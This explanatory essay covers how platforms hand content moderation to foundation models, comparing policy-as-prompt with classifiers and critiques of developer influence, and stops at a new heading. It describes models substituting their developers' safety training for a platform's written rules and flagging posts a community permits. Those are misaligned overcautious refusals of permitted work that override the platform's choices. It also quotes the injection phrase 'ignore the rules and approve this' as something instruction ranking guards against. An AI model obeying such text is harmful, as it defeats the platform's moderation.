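# Delegating Platform Moderation Rules to the Values Built into Foundation Models

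## From platform rules to model decisions

Content moderation is the work of deciding what users may post on an online platform and what happens to posts that break its rules. A platform can remove a post, restrict who sees it, label it, or demote it so that fewer people see it. For most of the history of social media, people made the difficult decisions and fairly simple software made the easy ones. Platforms increasingly give both kinds of decision to foundation models. A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that it or others adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini.

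No written rule settles every post. When a rule leaves a gap, a human reviewer fills it with training, a supervisor's advice and common sense. A model's decision depends on its "built-in judgment", the tendency it acquired from its developer's training to decide a case one way when the instructions leave it open. A platform that leaves the content of a rule to that judgment, and not only the rule's application, has delegated part of its rule-making, perhaps unintentionally.

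### Moderation before general-purpose models

A large platform usually keeps two versions of its rules. The public version, under a name such as Community Standards, is fairly short and general. Reviewers work from longer internal guidance, with definitions, lists and examples that cover questions such as which groups the hate speech rule protects, whether a comparison with an animal counts as an attack, and what to do when someone quotes a slur to complain about it. The internal guidance determines much of what a rule means in practice, because two reviewers who had only the public version would often decide the same post differently.

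Software has long done the first sorting of posts, and the simplest kind searches for words. On Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, a tool called Automod usually looks for specific words, phrases or patterns, as Horne (2026) explained in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. A more advanced tool, the classifier, is a statistical model that learns patterns from example posts that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not. It gives each new post a score, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it has chosen. The classifier imitates the labellers' interpretation of the policy and never uses the policy document itself. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, traces many inconsistencies in older moderation systems to this extra step of interpretation.

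The best-known classifier of the past decade was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives a critical history of it. A publisher sent in a comment and got back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. The score expressed the model's confidence, so 0.8 did not mean that four in five such comments were harmful. Jigsaw had set the scale using a sample in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. The service scored only the first 501 characters of each comment, without the conversation around it. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. That result does not follow from the definition. It came from somewhere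 in the training that outsiders could not identify, which shows that built-in judgment predates language models.

People reviewed the posts that software could not handle. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has employed thousands of contractors around the world to review flagged and reported posts, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Some came from outsourcing firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Users could appeal a decision, and a person would usually look at the post again.

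### What happens when a model reviews a post

First, a user report, a keyword filter or a cheap classifier flags a post for closer review. Language models cost much more to run than the older tools, so the design Wisniak describes uses simple systems for plain cases such as spam and sends harder ones to the model.

The platform's software assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives. It typically contains a rule, the post, sometimes the surrounding conversation, and a request for an answer in a fixed form, such as "violates" or "does not violate". If the rule is the platform's own written policy, the method is called policy-as-prompt. The platform no longer needs a new set of labelled examples to change a rule, because it can edit the text instead.

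A language model produces its answer piece by piece, calculating from all the text so far how probable each possible next word is. When the policy plainly covers a post, one verdict will normally be far more probable than the other. The model still calculates these probabilities if the policy doesn't address the post, so the platform still gets a verdict. The platform can offer a third option, "unclear", but then the model also decides which posts are unclear.

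Last, the platform's software turns the answer into an action. It may remove or demote the post, or put it in a queue for a human reviewer. It may also send the user a reason the model wrote. European Union law requires some explanation.

Four layers shape the model's decision, and the deepest is training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the model learns, among many other patterns, those that go with hate speech or incitement. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. This stage usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards those they preferred.

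Another layer is the developer's own rules about what the model should treat as harmful, how cautious it should be, and which requests it should refuse. The developer builds most of these in through fine-tuning, so they are hard to separate from the training, but it can also add standing instructions or filters that operate alongside whatever a customer writes. The platform's prompt comes next, followed by the user's post. Because the post reaches the model as text, just as the instructions do, a user can try to hide instructions in it.

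A platform that rents a model over the internet controls the prompt, which posts go in, how much context goes with them, and what follows from the answer. It has no say over the pre-training or the developer's rules and generally cannot inspect either. Some platforms also fine-tune someone else's model on their own labelled posts, which they can do if the developer sells that option or if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run a fixed copy. Wisniak reports that companies without their own language model typically fine-tune a third party's model, prompt it, or both, and that several start-ups act as intermediaries by selling models they have already fine-tuned for moderation.

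Only a company that trains its own model controls every layer except the post, and even that control is not quite complete. The company chooses the data and the ratings, but it cannot know in advance what the finished model will decide about a particular post.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much a platform delegates depends on what it gives the model. Suppose a platform forbids hateful posts, and someone comments under a local news story about house prices, "Boomers wrecked this town. Can't wait till they're all gone." It is unclear whether the rule protects generations and whether "gone" means dead or moved away.

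Suppose first that the platform trains its own model. Its policy staff decide whether age groups count, and its labellers mark a few hundred posts of this type accordingly, including some with ambiguous phrases like "gone". The platform has then settled both points. If nobody labels such posts, the model's answer will depend on patterns it learned from the rest of its training, and may surprise the platform as much as the user. The platform can still correct the model because it owns it.

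Now suppose the platform rents a model and gives it a detailed policy that lists age among the protected characteristics, forbids wishing death on a protected group, and permits criticism of a group's conduct. The platform has decided that boomers are a protected group, but the model must still use its built-in judgment to interpret "gone". The staff could add a line about euphemisms for death, though the next awkward post will probably depend on a different word. The platform delegates little here, and less as the policy gets longer, provided that the model follows it.

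A platform in more of a hurry might ask only whether the post is hateful, yes or no. The model then decides both points. If it regularly answers yes to posts of this kind, the platform in effect has a rule protecting generations that none of its staff wrote. The developer wrote this rule only in a loose sense, since it most likely never considered boomers. It trained a general notion of hatefulness into the model, and the model's answer about boomers resulted from that training.

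The last option is to adopt the categories of a developer's moderation service. Some of these services use a guard model, which is specially trained to flag harmful content, usually against its developer's own list of categories. The platform submits the post and receives a verdict or a score for each category. The developer's definition of hate determines whether age counts, and its training examples determine what "gone" means. The platform chooses which categories to use, where to set the threshold and what to do with a post that exceeds it.

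With Perspective, the question of whether boomers are a protected group would not have arisen, because toxicity concerns rudeness and its effect on a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's public definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while its instructions to annotators let them apply the label for either reason alone. A publisher that agreed with the public definition was therefore enforcing a broader one.

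Adopting a developer's categories may not hand over more control than asking a model about one vague word, such as "hateful". The platform gives up the wording of the rule, but it usually gets a published definition that it can read, compare with its own policy and reject, which it lacks when it asks only about the word. Real systems also combine degrees of delegation, for instance by using a developer's service to flag suspicious posts and a prompt with a detailed policy to decide them.

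### How far the change has gone

Meta has publicly gone furthest in letting models make moderation decisions. Wisniak recounts that by February 2024, Meta was testing language models it had trained on its Community Standards. It was also using such models to take posts out of the human review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. This was a cautious start, because the worst error a model can make in this role is to leave up a post that breaks the rules. In a May 2025 integrity report quoted by the American public radio station WYSU (2025), Meta wrote that it was relying more on AI to enforce its policies.

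Meta took a larger step on 19 March 2026, when it announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the new tools as built on large language models. Meta promised to switch over only where a system had consistently outperformed its existing methods, and to keep people involved in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to law enforcement. It named scams, illicit drug sales and repetitive reviews of graphic content as work that suits the technology. In most of these areas, the rule is fairly clear and the difficulty is volume or evasion, so they involve less delegation than hate speech or satire would.

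Meta also wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its Community Standards would not change and that the "only thing changing" is how the company enforces them. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of delegation is about whether that can be strictly true. A different interpreter applying the same text may well reach different decisions on posts near the edge of a rule.

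In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. According to heise's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The figures come from unnamed insiders, and the secondhand accounts disagree about when models took over the first half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places this in 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) places it in 2026.

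The statistic counts only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. Older automated systems already handled many posts that no person saw, so half of human review requests is not half of all moderation decisions. But the cases that used to reach people were presumably the harder ones, where built-in judgment matters most. Meta says the models made fewer mistakes than human reviewers in its tests, while employees complain of wrongful removals, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

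Meta is one of the very few platforms that can train their own foundation models, yet it reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation until it told employees to switch to Muse Spark, a model from its own laboratory. Until then it relied on another company's model, though heise adds that the training of Meta's moderation models drew on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. With Muse Spark, Meta is both platform and developer, so any delegation happens inside one company, which is not an option for smaller platforms that rent a model.

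The clearest evidence at TikTok is its staffing cuts. In July 2026 the company cut trust and safety jobs for a second consecutive year, with losses reported in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reports that the cuts affected hundreds of moderators and links them to a move towards AI moderation. By November, Elton (2026) was describing a pivot to "AI-first moderation" in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

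Malinga (2026) reports in *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* that TikTok removed 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them before any user had reported them. These figures show how much detection the company has automated, but not whether it used language models, because an older classifier could have found those videos just as well.

Reddit's version is closer to policy-as-prompt, except that the platform's users write the policy. Its Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit opened it to more communities in August 2026. Horne reports that Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities, that using it is optional, and that each community's moderators choose whether the system flags suspected violations for review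 or removes them automatically. Community rules are often a single line. A rule like "be civil" gives a model very little text from which to infer intent, so the arrangement becomes closer to the one-word kind of delegation.

Perspective, the most widely used of the older tools, will stop working after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media used it.

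Some smaller users of Jigsaw's Perspective API are already replacing it with general-purpose models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one person asks whether to switch to "general LLM solutions" and another answers yes. A third has been trying a version of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Forum owners who switch can write their own rule instead of accepting Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but they have to write it well. An owner who types "remove toxic comments" into the prompt replaces Jigsaw's public definition with the unstated one of the model's developer.

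### Precision and recall

Claims that a model moderates better or worse than people are usually based on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts in a day, and 200 of them break its rule on harassment. A model removes 240 posts, 160 correctly and 80 wrongly. Its precision is 160 out of 240, or about 67%, and its recall is 160 out of 200, or 80%. If the platform made the system more cautious, it might remove only 120 posts, 108 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 90%, but recall would fall to 54%, and 92 harassing posts would stay up. Platforms face this trade-off with any imperfect system, and whether to favour precision or recall is a policy choice.

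Companies do not always use the words in this sense. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) measures "enforcement precision" by the share of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter that the company removed incorrectly, which was less than 0.1%. The denominator includes everything anyone posted, and nearly all of that was never likely to be removed. The first model in the example removed 80 innocent posts out of 100,000, or 0.08%, so it would meet Meta's figure even though one in three of its removals was wrong.

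Both measures also require someone to decide which 200 posts broke the rule. Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which is sensible, but means that a high score shows agreement with those reviewers. If they would have left the comment about boomers up, a model that removes it has made an error, even though the same removal would count as correct with other reviewers. A platform that asked its model only about "hateful" posts has nothing to score the model's decisions against until it decides what the word covers.

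## The case for models that apply a written policy

Supporters of policy-as-prompt agree that a model brings some judgment of its own to each post, but argue that human reviewers and older classifiers do too. With a model, they say, a platform can at least read the rule it is enforcing, change it and check the results. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI, has made this argument at greatest length, often with Samidh Chakrabarti, a former head of civic integrity at Meta. Both have a commercial interest in the argument because they founded Zentropi, which builds moderation software on this principle.

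### Human reviewers' unwritten rules

In a March 2024 talk at Harvard, which Iyer (2024) reproduces in *Transcript*, Willner divided moderation into choosing values and sorting posts. Most public argument is about values, but he thinks platforms fail mainly at sorting. Around 2010, for example, Facebook faced a controversy over breastfeeding photos. He said that deciding to allow them was easy, but getting reviewers to distinguish them consistently from other nudity was very hard.

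By his account, reviewers rarely work from the rules themselves. They read the document, form a rough version that keeps them out of trouble with their boss, and apply it until someone corrects them. A longer document would not help much, because a person making a thousand decisions a day can't use more than about five or six pages. Outsourced trust and safety workers at Airbnb stayed about nine months on average, so the reviewers' own versions of the rules kept changing too.

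When Facebook first outsourced nudity review to India, its rules listed prohibited images and then banned anything else that was sexually explicit. The reviewers promptly began removing photos of people kissing and holding hands. By leaving "sexually explicit" undefined, Facebook had delegated the decision to the reviewers' norms, just as a platform delegates to a model's values when its policy leaves a term undefined.

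In Willner's most alarming example, Facebook asked twelve full-time employees, who had been reporting child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for a year, to decide separately which items to report. They agreed about 40% of the time. He presumably meant that all twelve gave the same answer, since two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree half the time. Even if each employee gave the usual verdict 93% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would agree on only about 42% of items. Experienced staff evidently differed over how to apply a rule that nobody disputes, but less than a reader might assume from the 40% figure.

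A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions predicts what they would have done, including their mistakes. It also falls behind when a rule changes, because the platform has to retrain its reviewers, wait for them to label thousands of posts under the new rule, and then retrain the classifier.

### What the platform gains

A model receives the policy with every post, so it does not have to rely on memory, and it does not get bored or tired. A platform that decides to protect age groups from hate speech can add "age" to its list of protected characteristics, and the new wording applies from the next post. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes building a tool in about an hour to catch requests to undress real people in photos. It worked well on examples collected from X, though he had not tried it on a second set.

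A model can also name the clause it applied, which a reviewer who made a thousand decisions yesterday usually can't. Willner does not think it matters whether the model "really" reasons, as long as its explanation helps a policy writer find and fix the faulty sentence.

He concedes that models have biases but argues that one fixed set of biases is easier to study and correct than those of a workforce that turns over every nine months. His argument holds only while the platform keeps the same model. Even then, the model can give different answers to an identical prompt with its randomness setting at zero.

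### Drafting, testing and revising

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, that one annotator's misreading matters little when a classifier learns from thousands of labelled posts. With policy-as-prompt, there is no such dataset to offset mistakes, so the prompt's wording must convey the whole policy.

A policy written for a model is worded differently from one a lawyer or a community manager would write. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) advise using headings and lists, defining each important term once and repeating it exactly, and splitting a broad ban into narrow categories that each list what they include and exclude. They found that if a hate speech policy does not say which groups it protects, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected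 group.

They also compare the categories in a policy to a series of sieves. If a post fits an early category, the model tends to assign it there, so a platform can make the model use a category more often by moving it up the page. A human reader would attach no meaning to that change.

The team then has the model apply the draft to sample posts that people have already labelled, and reviews the disagreements. A disagreement may mean that the policy needs another sentence or that the human label was wrong. Willner recalls one case where the model's explanation changed his own mind. When GPT-4 first became available inside OpenAI, he and a couple of engineers needed only a week or two of this work to get the model to agree with his decisions over 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement between one model and one person, so it isn't comparable to the 40% agreement among twelve people.

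The method is sensitive to details that should not matter. Palla and colleagues tested it on 2,115 texts, mostly requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with headings and bullet points did best, and a wordy one did worst. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, reached 78.90% and 78.97% accuracy but produced different verdicts on some texts. On a real platform, a change to the policy's punctuation could reverse a user's removal without anyone noticing, because overall accuracy would stay about the same. Newer models may be more consistent, but a platform would have to test them.

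In the same experiment, adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though not equally in every category, while adding words without new content did not help. Policies may also have a maximum useful length. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a practical guide to an OpenAI moderation model, reports that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but that early testing favoured 400 to 600, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. That is much shorter than the five or six pages Willner allows a human reviewer, and it weakens the argument that a model can make good use of a platform's entire rulebook.

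Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without one, a platform that finds a bad decision can't easily tell whether the policy, the phrasing or the model caused it.

### Models built to follow the supplied policy

Some supporters have concluded that an ordinary model is the wrong tool, however well it is instructed. Willner concedes that even the most advanced models "tend to give classifications consistent with their own safety training", so a platform can write one rule and get the model developer's rule instead. His remedy is to train a model specifically to avoid this.

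In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote a policy, for instance on hate speech, and had a language model reword it without changing the meaning. An automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people examined the posts and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two wordings produced nearly the same labels.

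Next they wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy. In some subject areas they also made small changes, such as removing one group from the protected list, which gave them about 15 to 25 versions in those areas. The same post might break one version and comply with another. They trained a fairly small open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on all these contradictory examples together. A model that relied on a general sense of what hate speech looks like would keep getting the wrong answer, so the training rewarded attention to the policy's text.

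The researchers tested their model CoPE alongside GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, on posts and policy versions that were not in CoPE's training data.

| Rule | CoPE: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% / 93% | 97% / 78% |
| Toxicity | 93% / 87% | 64% / 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% / 83% | 95% / 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% / 93% | 84% / 93% |
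| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 100% / 17% |

On harassment, everything GPT-4o flagged broke the policy, but it missed 83% of the violations. That would be expected if it applied a much narrower definition of harassment than the written one. Inconsistent labels could also explain part of the result, a possibility Chakrabarti and colleagues raise for CoPE's own weak score. CoPE and GPT-4o tied on a set of hate speech posts labelled by other researchers.

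The labelling method could miss some errors because people checked only the posts on which the two wordings led to different verdicts. If the GPT-4 tool's built-in judgment made it misread both wordings in the same way, nobody checked the post. CoPE may therefore have learned some of the prior notions it was meant to avoid.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open-weight model that takes a policy and a post as separate inputs and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site to find fake reviews. The model follows an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool, which was trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The platform supplies the rule, but this training taught the tool to interpret rules as OpenAI's experts do.

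In OpenAI's main test, a model had to apply several policies to a text at once and scored a point only if it got every one right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives 46.3% for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, 32.5% for the same model before the special training, and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, then a leading general-purpose model. The scores are low partly because one error loses the point. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47% if its errors were independent. The 14-point gain from the special training suggests that ordinary training leaves the ability to follow a supplied policy underdeveloped. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so a platform may have to give up some accuracy to get a rule it can edit.

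Neither model fully provides the promised explanation. CoPE returns only a 0 or a 1, without reasons. OpenAI warns that the reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can include language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. A policy writer can still use such reasoning to look for problems, as Willner suggests, but it is weak evidence of why a particular post was removed.

### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

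The largest performance claims come from Meta. In May 2025 it wrote only that it was "beginning to see" language models surpass people "for select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it published early results from its newer systems. One found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Another helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. A third caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Only the third result compares the accuracy of models and people on the same kind of work.

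By November, Meta was giving general figures. It told the Guardian, in a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. The Decoder had given the same two numbers in its account of the Financial Times report from June.

A 13% reduction in errors means little without the original error rate. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the reduction brings that to 8.7, and if they get one wrong, to 0.87. The overall error rate can also fall while some users fare much worse. If reviewers wrongly removed 90 English posts and 10 Swahili ones, and a model wrongly removed 60 and 27, the model would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but nearly three times as many on Swahili posts. Meta's figures don't show whether anything like this has happened, but its employees told the Guardian that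 the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English.

A simple count of errors also hides their severity, because a wrongly deleted account and a wrongly deleted comment each count as one error. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake.

Meta's one result from outside the tests is a drop in the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits to language models. This supports the claim that the models find more violations, but not the claim that they make fewer mistakes, since a system that removed too much would also lower prevalence.

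None of this shows that the models follow the written Community Standards more faithfully. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions both to train the models and to score them, so the models may have become better at imitating its best reviewers, including the unwritten norms those reviewers apply. Meta might be happy with that, but imitating reviewers is closer to what the old classifiers did than to applying a written policy.

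### Sparing the reviewers

Apart from accuracy, one argument for these models is that they could spare reviewers from spending their days looking at abuse, gore and threats. Willner thinks it is wrong to keep asking people to do this if a machine can. He compares better pay, breaks and counselling to designing "a better radiation suit" when a robot could do the job. He also objects to the common demand that platforms hire more reviewers from groups targeted by abuse, because this asks victims of hateful speech to spend their working hours reading it.

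He expects job losses and accepts them because he considers the jobs harmful, though some of the people who hold them may disagree. Some people will still be exposed to harmful posts, because someone has to label the posts used to test a model and decide the cases it sends back. But far fewer people are exposed when a platform needs them to check only a sample rather than review everything, and this benefit holds even if the models are only as accurate as the reviewers they replace.

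### What the case requires

The argument about control depends not only on equal accuracy but also on a policy clear enough that people reading it separately would nearly always reach the same verdict. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only in English, required agreement of at least 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many of the rules that platforms argue about most, such as those on misinformation and satire, would be hard to write within those limits.

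A platform could rewrite its rules until a model can apply them. Palla and colleagues fear that platforms will come to prefer rules a model handles well over rules that suit their communities. The platform would still write every rule, but it would be limited to rules the model can apply.

The model must also follow the written policy when it conflicts with the model's training. High accuracy on typical posts can't establish this, because a model that ignored the policy would still get most of them right. A better test uses content that the platform permits but the developer trained the model to treat as harmful, or content that the platform forbids but the developer trained the model to treat as harmless. An independent benchmark on posts from the social network Bluesky examines how models behave in such cases.

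Finally, the platform has to draft, test and revise its policy. Meta and Spotify can pay for that work, but a forum with two volunteer moderators may prefer a ready-made policy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced the release of a set of teen safety rules formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A forum that pastes them in unchanged can still read and edit its policy, but OpenAI has supplied both the rules and the model that interprets them.

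## The case that the developer becomes the rule-maker

Critics of delegation argue that although a platform can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, doing so achieves less than it seems to, because a model trained by another company still determines what the words mean for borderline posts. Facebook's outsourced reviewers in India also filled a gap in the rules with their own norms when they began removing photos of people kissing, but Facebook could ask them why and tell them to stop. A platform that rents a model can rarely question the people who trained it, and the platform's users never can.

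### Choices that travel with the model

Wisniak gives the broadest version of this argument in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*. Only a few companies can afford the data and computing power that a large foundation model needs, so a choice one of them makes in training affects every platform that builds on its model, unless the platform notices the effect and removes it with further training.

Hendrix (2025), in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation*, records Wisniak's main example. If Meta treated pro-Palestinian posts as terrorist content and its open-weight model Llama learned to do the same, a platform that builds on Llama would also remove such posts, even if it had written no rule about them. Harmful posts that Llama classifies as harmless would stay up on every platform built on it.

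A developer can become the rule-maker without anyone there intending it. Wisniak points out that a model predicts what is statistically likely from its training data, and that protest movements and sudden crises are by definition unusual. A model may misclassify a new slogan as extremism if the slogan rarely appears in that data. The people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning also add their own attitudes. Wisniak describes them as a homogeneous, highly educated group, mostly from Silicon Valley, though according to the same study, poorly paid workers in poorer countries label much of the data for AI systems. If so, the developer's instructions to those workers may matter more than anyone's personal views.

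The Palestinian example is hypothetical. Wisniak's evidence for it includes an opinion by Meta's Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, on how Meta treats the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". That opinion concerns Meta's rules for its own platforms and doesn't show that Llama absorbed them. Wisniak says that much of the work consisted of imagining possible harms and asking engineers and others whether they made sense, and that platforms gave only vague answers about how they use these models, even off the record. The study shows how a developer's choices could spread, but finding out whether models actually make the same mistakes would require measuring them.

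Publishers that used Perspective also all relied on one company's judgment, but they knew they were using a toxicity score. A platform that builds on Llama gets whatever view of terrorism the model learned along with grammar and general knowledge, and may not realise it.

### Detailed rules applied as standards

The old legal distinction between rules and standards helps to show who holds the power here. A rule settles in advance what people may do, while a standard names a concern and leaves the decision to whoever applies it. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses the common example of speeding. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 50 miles per hour, which is a rule, or driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a standard.

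A police officer needs only a speed camera reading to enforce the 50 mph rule. But the rule will catch a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road and miss a reckless one doing 45 in fog. The standard avoids both mistakes, but the officer and later the judge must weigh the weather and the traffic, and drivers can't be sure beforehand what is allowed. The legislature makes the important choice when it writes the rule, whereas the standard leaves that choice to the officer and the judge after the event.

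Facebook's written policy has become much more rule-based. By Keydar and colleagues' count, its section on hate speech had about 50 words in 2011, 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in 2025. The section now has definitions, exceptions and lists of forbidden comparisons. It also addresses the comment about boomers, because it protects age only when a post mentions it together with another protected characteristic. An attack on boomers as such therefore mostly falls outside the policy.

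A reviewer who knows that rule would leave the comment up. A language model may have the same rule in its prompt, but its decision also reflects everything else it has learned about contempt for groups of people. Keydar and colleagues argue that models therefore weigh context as a judge does when applying a standard, even when the platform has given them a rule. Users then read a fixed rule but are held to a standard of what is reasonable, which lawyers call a gap between "law on the books" and "law in action".

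They call what happens inside the model "rules by the millions". Training gives a model an immense number of small patterns about which words, tones and topics go together, and each pattern works like a tiny rule. The model combines them in a calculation too complex for anyone to follow. The verdicts can look as flexible as a human judge's, although every step is mechanical. Nobody wrote the patterns or can look up which of them decided a case.

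Keydar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of the American media. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech without an attribution and when it began "According to Steve Bannon", but not when it began "According to NYT". The definition did not mention sources, so the distinction came from Gemini. It may have some merit, since newspapers report ugly claims without endorsing them. But no platform wrote a rule that attributing a slander to the New York Times makes it acceptable, and anyone who discovered the distinction could exploit it.

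The experiment supports only part of the article's thesis. It gave the model a one-sentence definition, which leaves a large gap, and all sides agree that models fill gaps. The more important claim is that a model will loosen a detailed policy such as Meta's, and testing that would require giving the model such a policy. Keydar and colleagues also say that the model stays stable when irrelevant details change, but the three answers can't establish this because only the source varied.

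They anticipate the objection that a platform could fine-tune the model on its own rules. They answer that strict fine-tuning would make the model too literal. It might remove slurs that a group uses about itself, as the old word filters did, and the platform would lose the understanding of context it wanted from a language model. This is a serious problem for a model trained on a single rulebook, and CoPE was trained on contradictory policies to try to avoid it.

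Outside scrutiny concentrates on the written policy. The Oversight Board can recommend clearer wording, and it has told Meta to publish examples of banned slurs. In one of the Board's earliest cases, Facebook argued that it did not matter whether a machine or a person had removed the post, and asked the Board to look only at the outcome. Reviewing outcomes can expose a bad pattern, but only one post at a time and only when users appeal.

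Meta fits poorly with the claim that outside developers have taken over, because it trains its own models. In this case study, power moved from policy staff to a system that Meta's engineers trained, and no one, including the engineers, wrote its millions of tiny rules. For users, this may be worse than the situation Wisniak describes, in which a company made a choice and could be asked to change it.

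### What communities stop doing

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) begin *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* with the order in which a model prioritizes instructions. Developers train models to put the developer's instructions first, then those of the business building on the model, then the end user's. This ranking benefits platforms because it helps prevent users from getting a post approved by writing "ignore the rules and approve this" in it. But it also places the platform's policy below the developer's instructions. Moderators may believe they are setting a hard rule, but the model ranks it below instructions that they did not write and often can't see.

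A forum where drug users advise each other on safer doses might explicitly allow such posts and find that the model flags them anyway. How often this happens is unclear. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, and developers write most of their instructions to control what the model itself produces, not how it labels other people's posts. A platform that runs an open-weight model can also supply all the instructions itself, though the model keeps the training its developer gave it.

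The rest of the argument applies whether or not the model obeys. Neumann and colleagues regard moderation as part of how a community governs itself. Moderators argue about difficult cases, members appeal, and the rules change as a result. A volunteer who reads the reported comments every evening learns which joke has recently become a taunt. If a model handles those comments instead, the volunteers know less when they next revise the rules.

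The rules may also get worse. Some moderators will keep the prompt secret to stop people from evading it, so members will no longer know exactly what the rule is. Others will reword a rule because the model keeps misapplying it. The community's norms then depend partly on which rules the model can apply correctly, much as Palla and colleagues feared for platforms.

A community could lose all this with a perfectly obedient model, or with one it had trained itself, so the argument counts more against automation than against developers. The loss also depends on how a community uses the tool. Moderators who have Reddit's Rules Hub flag posts for review still see the cases, while those who let it remove posts automatically mostly don't. Neumann and colleagues want models only to assist or supplement human decisions, which is compatible with flagging posts for review. Their paper is short and conceptual,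 and it has no data from a community that has lost its expertise in this way. Willner's method of drafting a policy, in which people examine every disagreement with the model, would also preserve some of the discussion by moving it to an earlier stage.

### Whose choice is a removal?

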